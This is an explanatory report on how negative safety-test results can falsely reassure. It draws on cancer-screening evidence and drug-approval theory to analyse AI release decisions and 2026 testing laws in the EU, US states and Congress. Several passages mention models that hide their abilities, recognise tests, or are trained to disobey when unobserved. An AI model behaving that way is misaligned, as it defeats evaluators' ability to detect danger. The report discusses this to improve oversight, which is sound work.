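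*False-Negative Results in Screening Programs* (Petticrew, Sowden and Lister-Sharp, 2001) reported that many researchers expected false reassurance but few had demonstrated it. In one study, women whose biopsies were delayed by a negative mammogram were more likely to have cancer in their lymph nodes by the time of surgery. A British study found no difference in prognosis. In a Canadian screening trial, errors delayed diagnosis by 1 to 11 months in 35% of the cancers that appeared between screenings, but some British data showed no such effect. Petticrew and colleagues warned that the mixed results might reflect a shortage of good studies and did not show that false negatives were harmless.

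Evidence of delay is stronger for people who already had symptoms when a doctor gave them the all-clear. *Over-reassurance and undersupport after a 'false alarm'* (Renzi, Whitaker and Wardle, 2015) found 19 studies of such patients. Among 242 people with bowel cancer, those who first received another diagnosis waited 10.2 months for the right one, compared with 2.4 months for the rest. In a survey of 3,005 women with breast symptoms, the most common reason for not seeing a doctor about a lump was having already seen a doctor about it.

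These figures probably overstate the effect of reassurance. A cancer with vague symptoms is easier to miss and takes longer to find, whatever the patient believes. Some patients stayed away because a doctor had dismissed their worries and they feared looking foolish, not because they felt reassured. Most of the 19 studies were small, relied on patients' memories and had no control group. Renzi and colleagues also excluded screening, where people have no symptoms to explain away.

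For *The contribution of a negative colorectal screening test result to symptom appraisal* (2018), Barnett, Weller and colleagues interviewed 26 people who had developed bowel cancer after a negative screening test. (This Barnett is not Thiergart's co-author.) Most had taken the result as an "all clear", although the letter told them to see a doctor about any symptoms. When symptoms came, many did not think of cancer or remember the test. Some who did remember it played down their symptoms and waited longer, but the result was seldom the main reason. Caring for a husband or wife, or a planned holiday, also led people to put off an appointment.

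*Understanding of a negative bowel screening result* describes focus groups whose members thought people might put off seeing a doctor for a while after a negative result, but not if symptoms persisted. They mostly expected other people to make this mistake. Their predictions are weaker evidence than the interviews, because people may not know how they would react to symptoms they have never had.

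A delay does not always make the outcome worse. *CA125 test result, test-to-diagnosis interval, and stage in ovarian cancer at diagnosis* found that women with ovarian cancer waited longer for a diagnosis if their blood test had been normal, but doctors found most of these cancers at an early stage. This may be because the test tends to miss less advanced cancers. The same may not be true of AI tests, because a model that is good at hiding its abilities could be both harder to flag and more dangerous.

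A negative result can mean little, as a British trial of a blood test for many kinds of cancer shows. Neal, Dolly and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a multi-cancer early detection test*, report that the test flagged 30.7% of the people who received a cancer diagnosis within a year and 0.45% of the others. In the running example, a test with these figures would lower the chance of danger from 10% only to 7.2% after a clean result, but raise it to 88% after a flag. About 1.5% of the screenings in the trial involved someone who turned out to have cancer, and the figure was still 1.1% after a negative result. Anyone who treated that result as an all-clear would have been relying on a reduction of less than half a percentage point.

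*Impact of Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test on Late-Stage Cancer Diagnosis* (Sasieni, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) compared 71,122 people who had their blood tested with 71,128 whose blood was only stored. The test found 937 cancers over three yearly rounds, but it did not achieve its main aim of reducing late-stage diagnoses. The two groups had almost the same rate of stage III and IV cancers among 12 types chosen in advance (ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.14). The tested group may have had fewer stage IV cancers, and the follow-up was short for a screening trial, so a benefit could still appear. For now, the trial is a reason not to judge a testing programme by the number of real dangers it finds.

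The trial cannot show whether negative results made anyone careless, because the researchers did not tell participants about them. *The National Health Service–Galleri multicancer screening trial* replies to critics of this choice that a trial of an experimental test could not have measured the effect of routine screening. Trial participants hear that the test may not work, whereas people in routine screening hear that strong evidence supports it and that a negative result means low risk, not zero risk. If this reply is right, how much a negative result reassures people depends partly on what they hear about the test, which testers can influence.

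### How people read AI test results

The medical evidence makes it plausible that AI tests create false reassurance, but it can't reliably show how much. Officials and developers usually have technical advisers, whereas patients often read a letter alone. But unlike a patient, who gains nothing from a missed cancer, a developer profits from treating a clean result as permission to release a model. AISI says its tests cannot designate a system as "safe", but people read a similar warning in the screening letters and then forgot it.

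Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, worry that the people who approve AI systems may not understand the evidence. A good safety case used to show that its writers understood the system. That inference is weaker when companies are in a hurry and use AI to write the documents, because they can then produce a coherent document that nobody has thought through.

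Barrett and colleagues propose that each decision-maker write a statement arguing that they understand enough to decide. The decision-maker would have to explain the safety argument, reason from it, predict what follows, challenge it and revise it when the evidence changes. They would also list what they do not understand and whether it matters. Barrett and colleagues worked through the method for an imaginary robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding assistant, and they devised tests of the decision-maker's understanding. They have not yet tried these tests, so nobody knows whether they would catch a decision-maker who had misread a test result that showed no danger.

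The decisions on Opus 4 and the four later models show developers taking more care after a worrying or uncertain result. False reassurance would occur when a developer left out a safeguard because a test found no cause for concern, so these decisions cannot show how common it is. Companies rarely announce safeguards they decided not to add. Anthropic did disclose that it had released Sonnet 3.7 without ASL-3 safeguards, but outsiders cannot tell whether the evidence justified this unless they know how often Anthropic's tests would have missed a dangerous model.

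Researchers could study the question by giving officials the same report of a clean result, varying only the test's stated sensitivity, and asking which safeguards they would keep. With the running example's figures, officials who understood the report would keep the safeguard at 20% sensitivity, find the choice close at 60%, and drop it if the test were as sensitive as the easy one. If they dropped it equally often in all three cases, they would be ignoring the test's sensitivity.

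## How a regulator can decide when tests leave doubt

A regulator can err by approving a dangerous new model or by blocking a safe one. A regulator who worried about only one of these errors would not need tests, because they could avoid the first by blocking every model or the second by approving every model. In the running example, suppose that *L*, the loss from releasing a dangerous model, is 15 times the benefit of releasing a safe one. The table shows the number of errors for 100 models.

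| Policy | Dangerous models approved | Safe models blocked | Cost of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release all untested | 10 | 0 | 150 |
| Hold all back | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Follow the test | 4 | 9 | 69 |

Following the test loses the least from errors, although it is the only policy that makes both kinds of error. Perfect decisions on the 100 models would be worth 90. Subtracting each policy's losses from 90 and dividing by 100 gives its value per model, which is −0.60 for untested release, 0 for holding back and 0.21 for following the test.

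Officials may still prefer to block too much, because a disaster is visible and nobody can point to what a blocked model would have achieved. Sometimes the harm from blocking is visible too. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes how Anthropic shut down its model Claude Fable for weeks in 2026 after the US government barred foreign nationals from using it. It argues that such shutdowns can disrupt businesses worldwide that rely on the models.

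*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* claims that delaying a frontier model could do more harm than delaying a medical treatment, because it could slow progress across the whole economy. This probably overstates the usual harm, since people waiting for a new model can still use the previous one and lose only the improvement. The same correction applies to *L*, because attackers can use the previous model too.

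### The burden of proof

At *L* = 15, releasing a model is worthwhile if its chance of being dangerous is below 6.25%. After a clean result, that chance is 4.7% if the test's sensitivity is 60%, but 9.0% if it is 20%. A regulator who knew the sensitivity could compare the chance of danger with the threshold. Without that knowledge, the regulator needs a default for doubtful cases, and assigning the burden of proof sets one. The model is withheld if the developer has to prove it safe, and released if the regulator has to prove it dangerous.

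The default also affects who produces evidence. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) borrows an argument from Judge Weeramantry's 1995 dissent at the International Court of Justice, where New Zealand was trying to continue its case against French nuclear tests. He thought that where damage might be irreversible, the party threatening it should bear the burden of proof, because that party may hold most of the information about it. AI developers are in a similar position. If their models are released by default, they gain little by looking for evidence of danger, but if the models are withheld by default, they have to produce evidence before they can sell them. They will still prefer to produce favourable evidence, so somebody else has to check it.

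Miotti (2023), who leads ControlAI, argues in *Taking control* that governments should put the burden of proof on developers. (Scholefield and colleagues credit the proposal to him and Akash Wasil.) A company training a model with more than a set amount of computing power would have to give "affirmative evidence of safety", which government inspectors would verify. Only an international consortium could develop models above a second, higher limit, which Miotti suggested starting at 10²⁴ operations, about the amount used to train the ChatGPT of the time. Today's leading models took far more, so companies could not have trained them under his plan, whatever evidence they offered.

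Miotti says a company might have to, for example, explain how its model reaches conclusions, know every fact the model has learned, or prove that getting around the safeguards would cost an attacker more than $100,000. He concedes that "in practice, AI experts do not know how to show affirmative safety". He finds this concerning and expects companies to look for new methods. *Safety Cases* observed in 2024 that researchers had called on developers to provide evidence of safety without specifying what it should look like.

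Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Affirmative safety*, try to fill that gap. They would accept evidence about a model's outputs, internal workings and training, and about the developer's security and emergency plans. In one check they propose, the developer would receive perhaps 100 models, an unknown number of them trained to disobey when nobody is watching. All the models would behave identically on the chosen inputs, so the developer would have to identify the deceptive ones from their internals alone. Passing would be much better evidence against deception than another clean test result. But Wasil and colleagues acknowledged that research on models' internals had not yet produced a finding that could meaningfully strengthen a safety argument.

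They also propose that regulators set a maximum acceptable risk for each kind of harm, such as an illustrative 1 in 100,000 for a major security threat from AI-enabled biological weapons. Tests alone could hardly show that a model meets this standard. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model always leads to the disaster. Starting from the running example's 10% risk, a developer would need 12 clean results from tests of the same quality with independent errors. If each test had a 10% false alarm rate, about 72% of safe models would be flagged at least once. If there were even a 1% chance that dangerous models can recognise and pass all 12 tests, the risk after 12 clean results would be about 0.4%, roughly 400 times the limit.

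A limit on risk also implies a value for *L*. Holding back every model with a risk above 1 in 100,000 makes sense if the disaster is about 100,000 times as bad as a safe release is good. If a safe release is worth $10 billion, the disaster would have to cost about $1,000 trillion, several times the world's annual output. That figure may be reasonable for human extinction, but it is much too high for most cyberattacks. Wasil and colleagues still give the same illustrative limit for AI hacking that leads to a major national security risk.

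Miotti's requirement would stop the development of the models it covers until better evidence is available. In the running example at *L* = 15, holding models back gives up a gain of 0.21 per model if the test has the higher sensitivity and avoids a loss of 0.39 per model if it has the lower one.

### Choosing without knowing the test's sensitivity

Tools, token budgets and evaluation awareness can change a test's sensitivity so much that a regulator could reasonably think either figure might be right. The next table shows the value of each choice in both cases. The last column gives each choice's largest regret, the most the regulator could lose compared with the best choice for the true sensitivity.

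| Choice | Sensitivity 60% | Sensitivity 20% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release untested | −0.60 | −0.60 | 0.81 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Follow the test | 0.21 | −0.39 | 0.39 |

Following the test is better than untested release in both cases, so a government whose only alternative is untested release should use the test without waiting to learn how good it is. The test is better at any sensitivity above 6%. This threshold is below the false alarm rate because at *L* = 15 the average untested release does harm, so even holding back models at random would prevent some of it.

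Choosing between following the test and holding models back is harder. A regulator who maximises expected value should follow the test only if they are at least 65% confident in the higher sensitivity. At 65%, the expected gain from following the test (0.65 × 0.21) equals the expected loss (0.35 × 0.39). At 50% confidence, following the test has an expected value of −0.09, so the regulator should hold models back. At 80%, the expected value is 0.09, so they should follow the test.

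But a regulator may have no good reason to choose 50% over 80%. Manski (2007), in *Adaptive Minimax-Regret Treatment Choice, With Application To Drug Approval*, points out that a decision-maker may not know enough to assign probabilities. He compares two rules that don't require them.

Under the worst-case rule, the regulator picks the choice whose worst outcome is least bad. Here the worst outcomes are −0.60, 0 and −0.39, so the regulator holds every model back. A clear weakness of the rule is that only the worst case counts. Suppose the regulator knew only that the sensitivity was between 45% and 95%. Following the test would be worth between −0.015 and 0.735, but under the rule the regulator would still hold every model back to avoid the possible loss of 0.015.

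Under the smallest-maximum-regret rule, which the statistician Leonard Savage suggested in 1951, the regulator picks the choice with the smallest figure in the table's last column. In the original case, this also means holding back, since 0.21 is less than 0.39. With a sensitivity between 45% and 95%, however, it means following the test, because the maximum regret is 0.015 for following the test and 0.735 for holding back.

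Manski shows that under the regret rule, mixing the two choices can be better than making either one alone. If the regulator follows the test for a share *x* of models and holds the rest back, the regret is 0.21(1 − *x*) when the test's sensitivity is 60% and 0.39*x* when it is 20%. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at *x* = 0.21/0.60, or 35%. The largest regret is then about 0.14, compared with 0.21 if the regulator holds back every model.

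His example is an imaginary epidemic with two possible treatments, one that saves everyone who takes it and one that saves nobody. A planner who maximises expected survival gives everyone the treatment more likely to work and may lose the whole population. A planner who follows the regret rule gives each treatment to half the people, so half are certain to survive.

The regret rule still requires judgement, because someone has to choose the range of possible sensitivities. If the regulator thought sensitivity might be as low as zero, the share would fall from 35% to 23%. The regulator would also find it hard to defend choosing models at random to a developer whose model it held back while approving a rival's similar model.

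The expected-value rule is better where the regulator has real evidence about sensitivity, because it is the only one of the three rules that can use that evidence. Where the regulator has only a range for it, the regret rule is less likely than the worst-case rule to give up a large benefit for a tiny gain in safety. The regret and worst-case rules, which don't use probabilities, never recommend untested release here.

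### Waiting for better information

A regulator can sometimes find out more before deciding. At 50% confidence, learning the test's true sensitivity first would be worth 0.105 per model, because the regulator could then follow the test if it was good and hold back if it was bad.

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that when better information is coming, a decision-maker should sometimes delay an irreversible act, even if acting now has a positive expected value and they are not averse to risk. Waiting keeps both choices open until the information arrives. A calculation that compares acting now with never acting leaves out the value of being able to choose later.

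Suppose the regulator is 80% confident that the test has the higher sensitivity, which makes following the test now worth 0.09. A one-month study would reveal the true figure. Models are useful for a year, so a month's delay loses a twelfth of the benefit but doesn't reduce the harm a dangerous model would do. Waiting for the study, then following the test only if its sensitivity proves to be the higher figure, is worth 0.11. The regulator should therefore wait, but no longer than about six weeks, because beyond that the lost benefit exceeds the value of the information.

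Now suppose the regulator can withdraw a model completely and the harm from a dangerous one builds up evenly over the year. The regulator can then follow the test at once and, if the study shows that the test is poor, withdraw the models the test cleared. This is worth 0.16, more than waiting. Waiting had value in the first case because nobody could undo a release.

The delay is justified only if it produces information. If nobody studies the test while models are held back, the public loses the benefit and gets nothing. Studies can also take too long. The laboratory trial of AI help for novices needed far more than the six weeks of delay that these figures justify.

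Blocking a model can have irreversible effects too. A patient may die before a useful model helps researchers find a treatment, or criminals may exploit a software flaw that a blocked model would have found first. Arrow, Fisher and Henry's argument supports blocking a model only where release is harder to undo than blocking. This is clearly the case when a developer publishes a model's weights, since anyone may have copied them by the time the danger becomes known. A model that runs on the developer's own servers is easier to withdraw, as the shutdown of Claude Fable showed.

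### Releasing a model in stages

In a staged release, a developer gives a model to a few users first and to more if nothing goes wrong. Developers already do this with some models, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that requiring affirmative evidence of safety would encourage staged releases.

Suppose the regulator lets every model with a clean result go to 10% of its users for a month, and this reveals half of the dangerous models. The regulator withdraws those and lets the rest go to all users for the remaining 11 months. The next table compares this with releasing the same models to everyone at once, still at *L* = 15.

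| Release after a clean result | Sensitivity 60% | Sensitivity 20% |
|---|---|---|
| To everyone at once | 0.21 | −0.39 |
| In stages, harm grows with use | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| In stages, harm is sudden | 0.15 | −0.45 |

If harm grows with the number of users and the length of time they have the model, staged release is better than holding the model back whether or not the test is good, so the regulator doesn't need to know which is true. Even at the lower sensitivity, release would be worthwhile if the first stage revealed at least about a third of the dangerous models.

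Staged release makes things worse if a single user can cause the whole disaster in the first month. Dangerous models do all their harm before anyone can withdraw them, and the public gets the safe ones later. Staging also makes things worse if someone steals the weights during the first stage, because withdrawing the official version leaves the stolen copy in use. Limiting the first stage to trusted organisations makes both misuse and theft less likely, but the regulator learns less. Trusted users are the least likely to try to build a weapon, so a month without incidents among them is weak evidence about what criminals would do.

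A first stage is most informative about ordinary failures, because even a tenth of users may have far more conversations with a model in a month than testers can try before release.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* also predicts that affirmative safety will ease the burden on businesses that build products with a model. This depends on developers sharing their evidence. Barrett and colleagues report that frontier developers do not currently give customers a safety case for the model, although a customer such as a robotics company could use one to argue that its own product is safe.

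### What drug approval can teach

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long had to balance the same two errors, approving a useless drug with side effects and rejecting one that works. By convention, a trial of a useless drug should have at most a 2.5% chance of a positive result, whatever the disease.

*Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) calculates what this false approval rate should be for different diseases. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and has few treatments, the result is 23.9% to 27.8%, about ten times the usual rate. For prostate cancer, the result is 1.2% to 1.5%, so the usual rate is too lenient.

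In an earlier version of *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) measure the severity of a disease by adding the deaths and the years of disability it causes, and dividing by the number of people who have it or died of it. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71, prostate cancer 0.05, and the side effects of medical treatment 0.07. Rejecting a drug that works against pancreatic cancer is about ten times as bad, per patient, as approving one that only causes side effects. For prostate cancer, approving the ineffective drug is slightly worse than rejecting the effective one. They assume that half of new drugs work, and choose the trial size and approval standard that minimise the expected harm.

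The best trial for pancreatic cancer is also smaller than the one for prostate cancer, with about 1,000 patients in each group instead of 2,400, because every extra patient delays an effective drug for everybody else.

By the same logic, AI approval should become stricter as the stakes rise. With the running example's prior and false alarm rate, following the test beats holding back only if the test's sensitivity is above 46% at *L* = 15, 73% at *L* = 30 and 92% at *L* = 100. A regulator who applied one fixed standard to every danger would repeat the mistake that Isakov and colleagues find in drug approval. But their calculation depends on estimates of how often drugs work and how different harms compare, and the equivalent estimates for AI would be much rougher.

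Manski also criticises the FDA for often judging drugs by surrogate outcomes, early measurements that stand in for what patients care about, such as how long they live. Surrogate outcomes resemble the proxy tasks in AI tests, and a larger trial does not make them any better. In February 2026 the FDA, which had normally required two trials, moved towards accepting one good trial plus confirmatory evidence, according to Pharmaceutical Commerce's *FDA Shifts Toward Single Trial Requirement for New Drug Approvals* (2026). On Manski's argument, dropping the second trial loses less information than it seems to if both trials would have used the same misleading surrogate.

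In *Adaptive Partial Drug Approval*, Manski (2009) proposes longer drug trials, with partial approval so that patients need not wait for them to finish. The company would get a renewable licence to sell a limited quantity while the trial continued. Experts would estimate the best and worst effects the drug might still have, and the regulator would apply the regret rule to that range to set the quantity. Manski argues that this could limit harm like that from Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks.

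In one of Manski's invented examples, patients on the old treatment live for an average of 3.5 of the next five years, and nothing is known about the new treatment. The rule gives the new treatment to 30% of patients at first. As results come in, the share changes to 28%, 35%, 50% and 98% over the next four years, then to 100% in the fifth. The share first falls to 28%, even though the new treatment's first-year death rate was only half the old one's, because those deaths lowered the best result the new treatment could still achieve. A regulator who used probabilities would probably have increased the share.

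### Where the comparison fails

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) describes what drug approval depends on. The regulator can identify the product, a molecule, and the companies working on it. It knows most of what can go wrong, such as liver damage, and has established ways to measure it. It can also see when a company runs a trial, and it would be hard to develop and sell a drug in secret.

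AI meets these conditions less well. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that regulators can easily define the product, and a model can change after approval. They add that nobody can put reliable probabilities on many of the harms, that the risks may spread from one place to another, and that many parties build and use a system. They expect better testing methods and experience with other AI rules to overcome some of these problems. They also think approval may work best in an industry with few firms, and AI has only a small number of leading developers.

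Approval also gives drug companies a reason to behave well, because much of their profit comes from new drugs that the regulator has not yet judged. The same incentive could work at least as well on AI developers, because they replace their models within months.

Of the options used for drugs, partial approval is the least suited to AI models. Limiting sales of a new drug protects everyone who doesn't take it, since they can't suffer its side effects. But an AI model can harm people who have never used it, and limiting the number of users protects them only if the harm depends on how many people have access.

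## What current rules do with incomplete test results

By December 2026, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois all had laws on testing the most capable AI models, and the US government was testing models by agreement with their developers. None of these arrangements requires a developer to pass a government test before releasing a model. They differ mainly in what the developer must do with the results. The table compares them with a bill in the US Senate and a plan that Australia announced in November.

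| Rule | Who must test | What a clean result permits | What follows a flag or an unclear result | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | The developer, and usually an outside evaluator | Release, if the developer judges all the risks acceptable | The developer reduces the risk and assesses it again | The EU's AI Office; the public sees summaries |
| California's SB 53 | The developer, by methods it publishes | Nothing extra, since release needs no approval | The developer follows its own published plan | State officials; the public sees summaries |
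| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California | As in California | As in California | A new state office; the public sees summaries |
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Auditors check compliance, not the model itself | Nothing extra | The audit can reveal a broken obligation | Independent auditors; the public sees summaries |
| US testing agreements and voluntary framework | Nobody; developers volunteer | Nothing extra | No published duty to act | A federal centre that has stopped publishing results |
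| White House Accord (voluntary) | Developers, through their own controls | Nothing extra | The developer's own team fixes the problem | An outside auditor and a committee of the company's board |
| S. 2938 (Senate bill) | The Department of Energy; developers must take part | Release | Release, with a federal report on the risks | The department and Congress |
| Australia's plan | Developers must allow independent tests | Undecided | Undecided | A new regulator |

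### Acceptable risk as a condition of release

The EU's AI Act sets special duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly those that are among the most capable and could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses this risk. *Article 55* requires the developer to test such a model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce its risks. The article does not set a score that would bar the model from the market.

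Most of the detail is in a voluntary code, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). A developer can follow the Code to help show that it complies with the Act, although following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A developer that doesn't follow it, such as Meta, which declined to sign in 2025, has to satisfy the Commission another way.

Under the Code's chapter on safety and security, the developer divides each risk into levels and decides in advance which levels are acceptable and which safeguards each one needs. It must complete a full assessment before putting a model on the market. If it finds a risk unacceptable, it must add safeguards and reassess the model, and it may go ahead only when it judges the risk acceptable. A clean test result is only part of the evidence, because the developer must also consider sources such as past incidents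 and keep monitoring the model after release.

This comes closer than any other current rule to making safety a condition of release, but the developer writes the standard and judges its own model by it. The Code limits that freedom by requiring a safety margin for weaknesses in the assessment, including tests that failed to elicit the model's full capabilities. In the running example, if the harm from a dangerous release is 15 times the benefit of a safe one, a clean result justifies release only when the test's sensitivity is above 46%, and weak elicitation could easily push it below that. A developer that took the margin seriously would want a better test or other evidence before releasing the model.

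The Code also tries to improve the tests. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), it requires elicitation that is at least state of the art and that matches both the abilities of likely attackers and the way people will use the model. The Code's examples include more computing power during the test, better tools and further training. This addresses one of the largest errors researchers have measured. A developer that tested with a small token budget could hardly claim to have matched an attacker with a large one. The standard is less useful against a misaligned model, which may have abilities that no attacker has found.

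Signatories must usually also bring in qualified outside evaluators. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), adequate access can include a model's internal activity, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories do not need an outside evaluator if the model is comparable to one they have already shown to be safe, or if they cannot find a suitable evaluator after reasonable efforts.

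The exemption for comparable models saves work, but if a test missed a danger in one model, the developer could use that result to exempt a near-copy from outside testing, even though reusing it adds no evidence. The exemption for developers who cannot find an evaluator weakens the rule most for the dangers that the fewest people know how to test.

Some of the Code's duties start long before release. Developers must run lighter tests at "trigger points", which they may define by time, computing power or the number of people with access. This partly addresses METR's complaint that a rule applying only at release comes too late. However, the lighter tests do not have to meet the Code's elicitation standard, so a clean result deserves less trust. Developers must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level they have already reached, and state the assumptions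 and uncertainties behind the estimate. Barnett and Thiergart proposed something similar in *Declare and Justify*, but they wanted development to stop if the developer could not defend its assumptions.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists requests for information, access to models and recalls among the Commission's powers. Under the Act, the Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and it can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can therefore disagree with a developer's judgement that a risk is acceptable and act after the model is released.

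The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, needs enough skilled staff to use these powers. In a statement introducing the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the chapter called for the office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff and recruit as AISI does, with head-hunters and unusually high pay for government work. They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years. Unless the Commission raises the threshold or hires many more people, the AI Office will have to accept most developers' assessments without checking them.

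Outsiders get much less information than the AI Office, which receives each developer's full safety framework within five business days of the developer confirming it. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, companies must publish summaries with "high-level descriptions" of their risk assessments and safeguards. The article describes this as a significant improvement, since some companies had published no framework at all. But a high-level description is unlikely to reveal a test's token budget or number of attempts, which outsiders need to estimate how often the test would miss a dangerous model.

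### Publishing results without needing approval

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, puts its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The state does not approve models or set a standard for them to meet. It can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation for false statements, missing reports and broken commitments, but not for releasing a model that did badly on a test.

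What a developer must do after a test flags a risk therefore depends on what it has promised. If the developer has committed in its framework to hold back a model after a certain result, releasing the model anyway could break the law. But the developer may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A law like this would have required Anthropic to explain why it removed its pledge to pause, but would not have prevented the removal.

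Under a disclosure law, a test prevents harm only if somebody acts on the published result. In the running example, suppose again that a dangerous release does 15 times as much harm as a safe one does good. Testing then leads to a loss of 0.60 per model if developers ignore every flag, and a gain of 0.21 if they hold back every flagged model. Developers would have to hold back about three quarters of flagged models for testing to do as well as releasing none.

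Developers may not go that far out of self-interest alone. In the example, a flagged model has a 40% chance of being dangerous. A developer would still expect to profit from releasing it if the developer received the whole benefit of a safe release but bore less than a tenth of the loss from a dangerous one. Disclosure can change this by increasing the developer's share of the loss. For example, customers may leave after reading the report, or a court may later treat the published warning as evidence of negligence.

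Disclosure can also discourage thorough testing. The developer that spends the most on elicitation is likely to find the most dangerous abilities, and then has to publish the most alarming summary. A competitor with a smaller token budget can truthfully report that it found nothing. The EU's Code reduces this advantage by setting a minimum standard for elicitation, while SB 53 mostly leaves the choice of method to the developer.

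New York's legislature first passed a stricter rule. The June 2025 version of the RAISE Act barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This would have given a test's warning legal force, because a developer that ignored it would have struggled to argue that the risk was reasonable. After negotiations with the governor, the final version dropped the ban and followed California's approach. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee developers, who will have to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

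Illinois will require independent audits from 2028, which address a different weakness. Outsiders mostly have to rely on the developer's account of what it did, and an auditor could check whether the company ran the tests it described and followed its own rules. But the audits would not make the tests more sensitive, so a developer that promised a weak test and ran it as described would still get a good report.

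### Testing by agreement

Federal testing is advisory. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI joined OpenAI and Anthropic in agreeing to let CAISI test their models early. CAISI can tell a developer what it found, but the agreements do not allow it to stop a release.

On 2 June, President Trump ordered another voluntary scheme, in which companies would show the government powerful new models before releasing them (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The tests assess models' ability to carry out cyberattacks (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline but did not publish it. The White House would not disclose who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The framework was still secret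 on 10 September, according to CBS News.

Officials have good reason to keep the test questions secret, but not to hide who runs the tests, what result gets a model flagged, or what companies have agreed to do when that happens. Without those facts, outsiders can't tell whether a clean result means anything.

CAISI has also become less open. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that the centre had stopped publishing its evaluations and had no permanent leader. The administration hired and fired one director within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It now reports informally to a White House office, and critics worry this could lead it to alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president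 could bring it more prominence and money.

A confidential warning can still persuade a developer to add a safeguard. But it puts no pressure on a developer that would rather ignore it, because customers, insurers and legislators never hear about it. Outside researchers also can't compare the centre's past warnings with what happened after release, which is one of the few ways to learn how good its tests are.

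On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). The accord is a single page of voluntary commitments, according to a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company is to monitor its models during training and use for dangers such as hacking and biological threats, and an internal team is to make sure that the monitoring works and fix any problems. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that, at a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to have an independent committee of each company's board review its compliance by the January date.

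Unlike the testing agreements, the Accord covers training as well as release, and continuous monitoring might catch behaviour that a short test would miss. But the companies set the minimum standards themselves, and by November the administration had not explained how it would check that they kept their promises. Auditors can only hold companies to written standards, and on this timetable they will be in place a month before the standards are ready.

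### A compulsory test with no pass mark

In September 2025, U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would make testing mandatory instead of voluntary. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, or S. 2938, covers any system whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. The Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up a testing programme. Developers would have to take part and hand over whatever the department needed, which could include code, training data and the model's weights. A developer that did not comply could not release its system, whether as a product or as open weights, and would face a fine of at least $1 million for each day of violation.

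The bill would require the department to test at least as aggressively as it expects real attackers to, using red teams with the skills of sophisticated criminals or hostile states. The department would then give the developer a formal report on the risks. But developers would only have to take the test before release, not pass it, so a developer that complied could lawfully release a model that the department had just found dangerous.

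If developers ignored the reports, the programme would prevent no dangerous releases, however good its tests were. Its main value would be in informing later decisions. Within 360 days the department would have to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent oversight, with recommendations on standards, certification and licensing, and it would update the plan every year. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

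The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett and Thiergart worked, published a favourable analysis of the bill, *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025). It gives its author's own views and calls the bill imperfect but "a great first step". In the author's view, the main benefit is that the government would learn almost everything about the most advanced systems before their release. Testing would also give officials technical skill, set a precedent for imposing even small burdens on AI development, and make the United States more credible in negotiations with other countries. This support for the bill is compatible with Barnett and Thiergart's distrust of clean results because, under the bill, a clean result never counts as proof of safety.

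The MIRI analysis also names two gaps. Developers would not have to disclose anything before training a system or using it internally, even though a superintelligent system could threaten everyone before its release. The permanent plan would not have to explain how the United States could verify that other countries were controlling the same danger.

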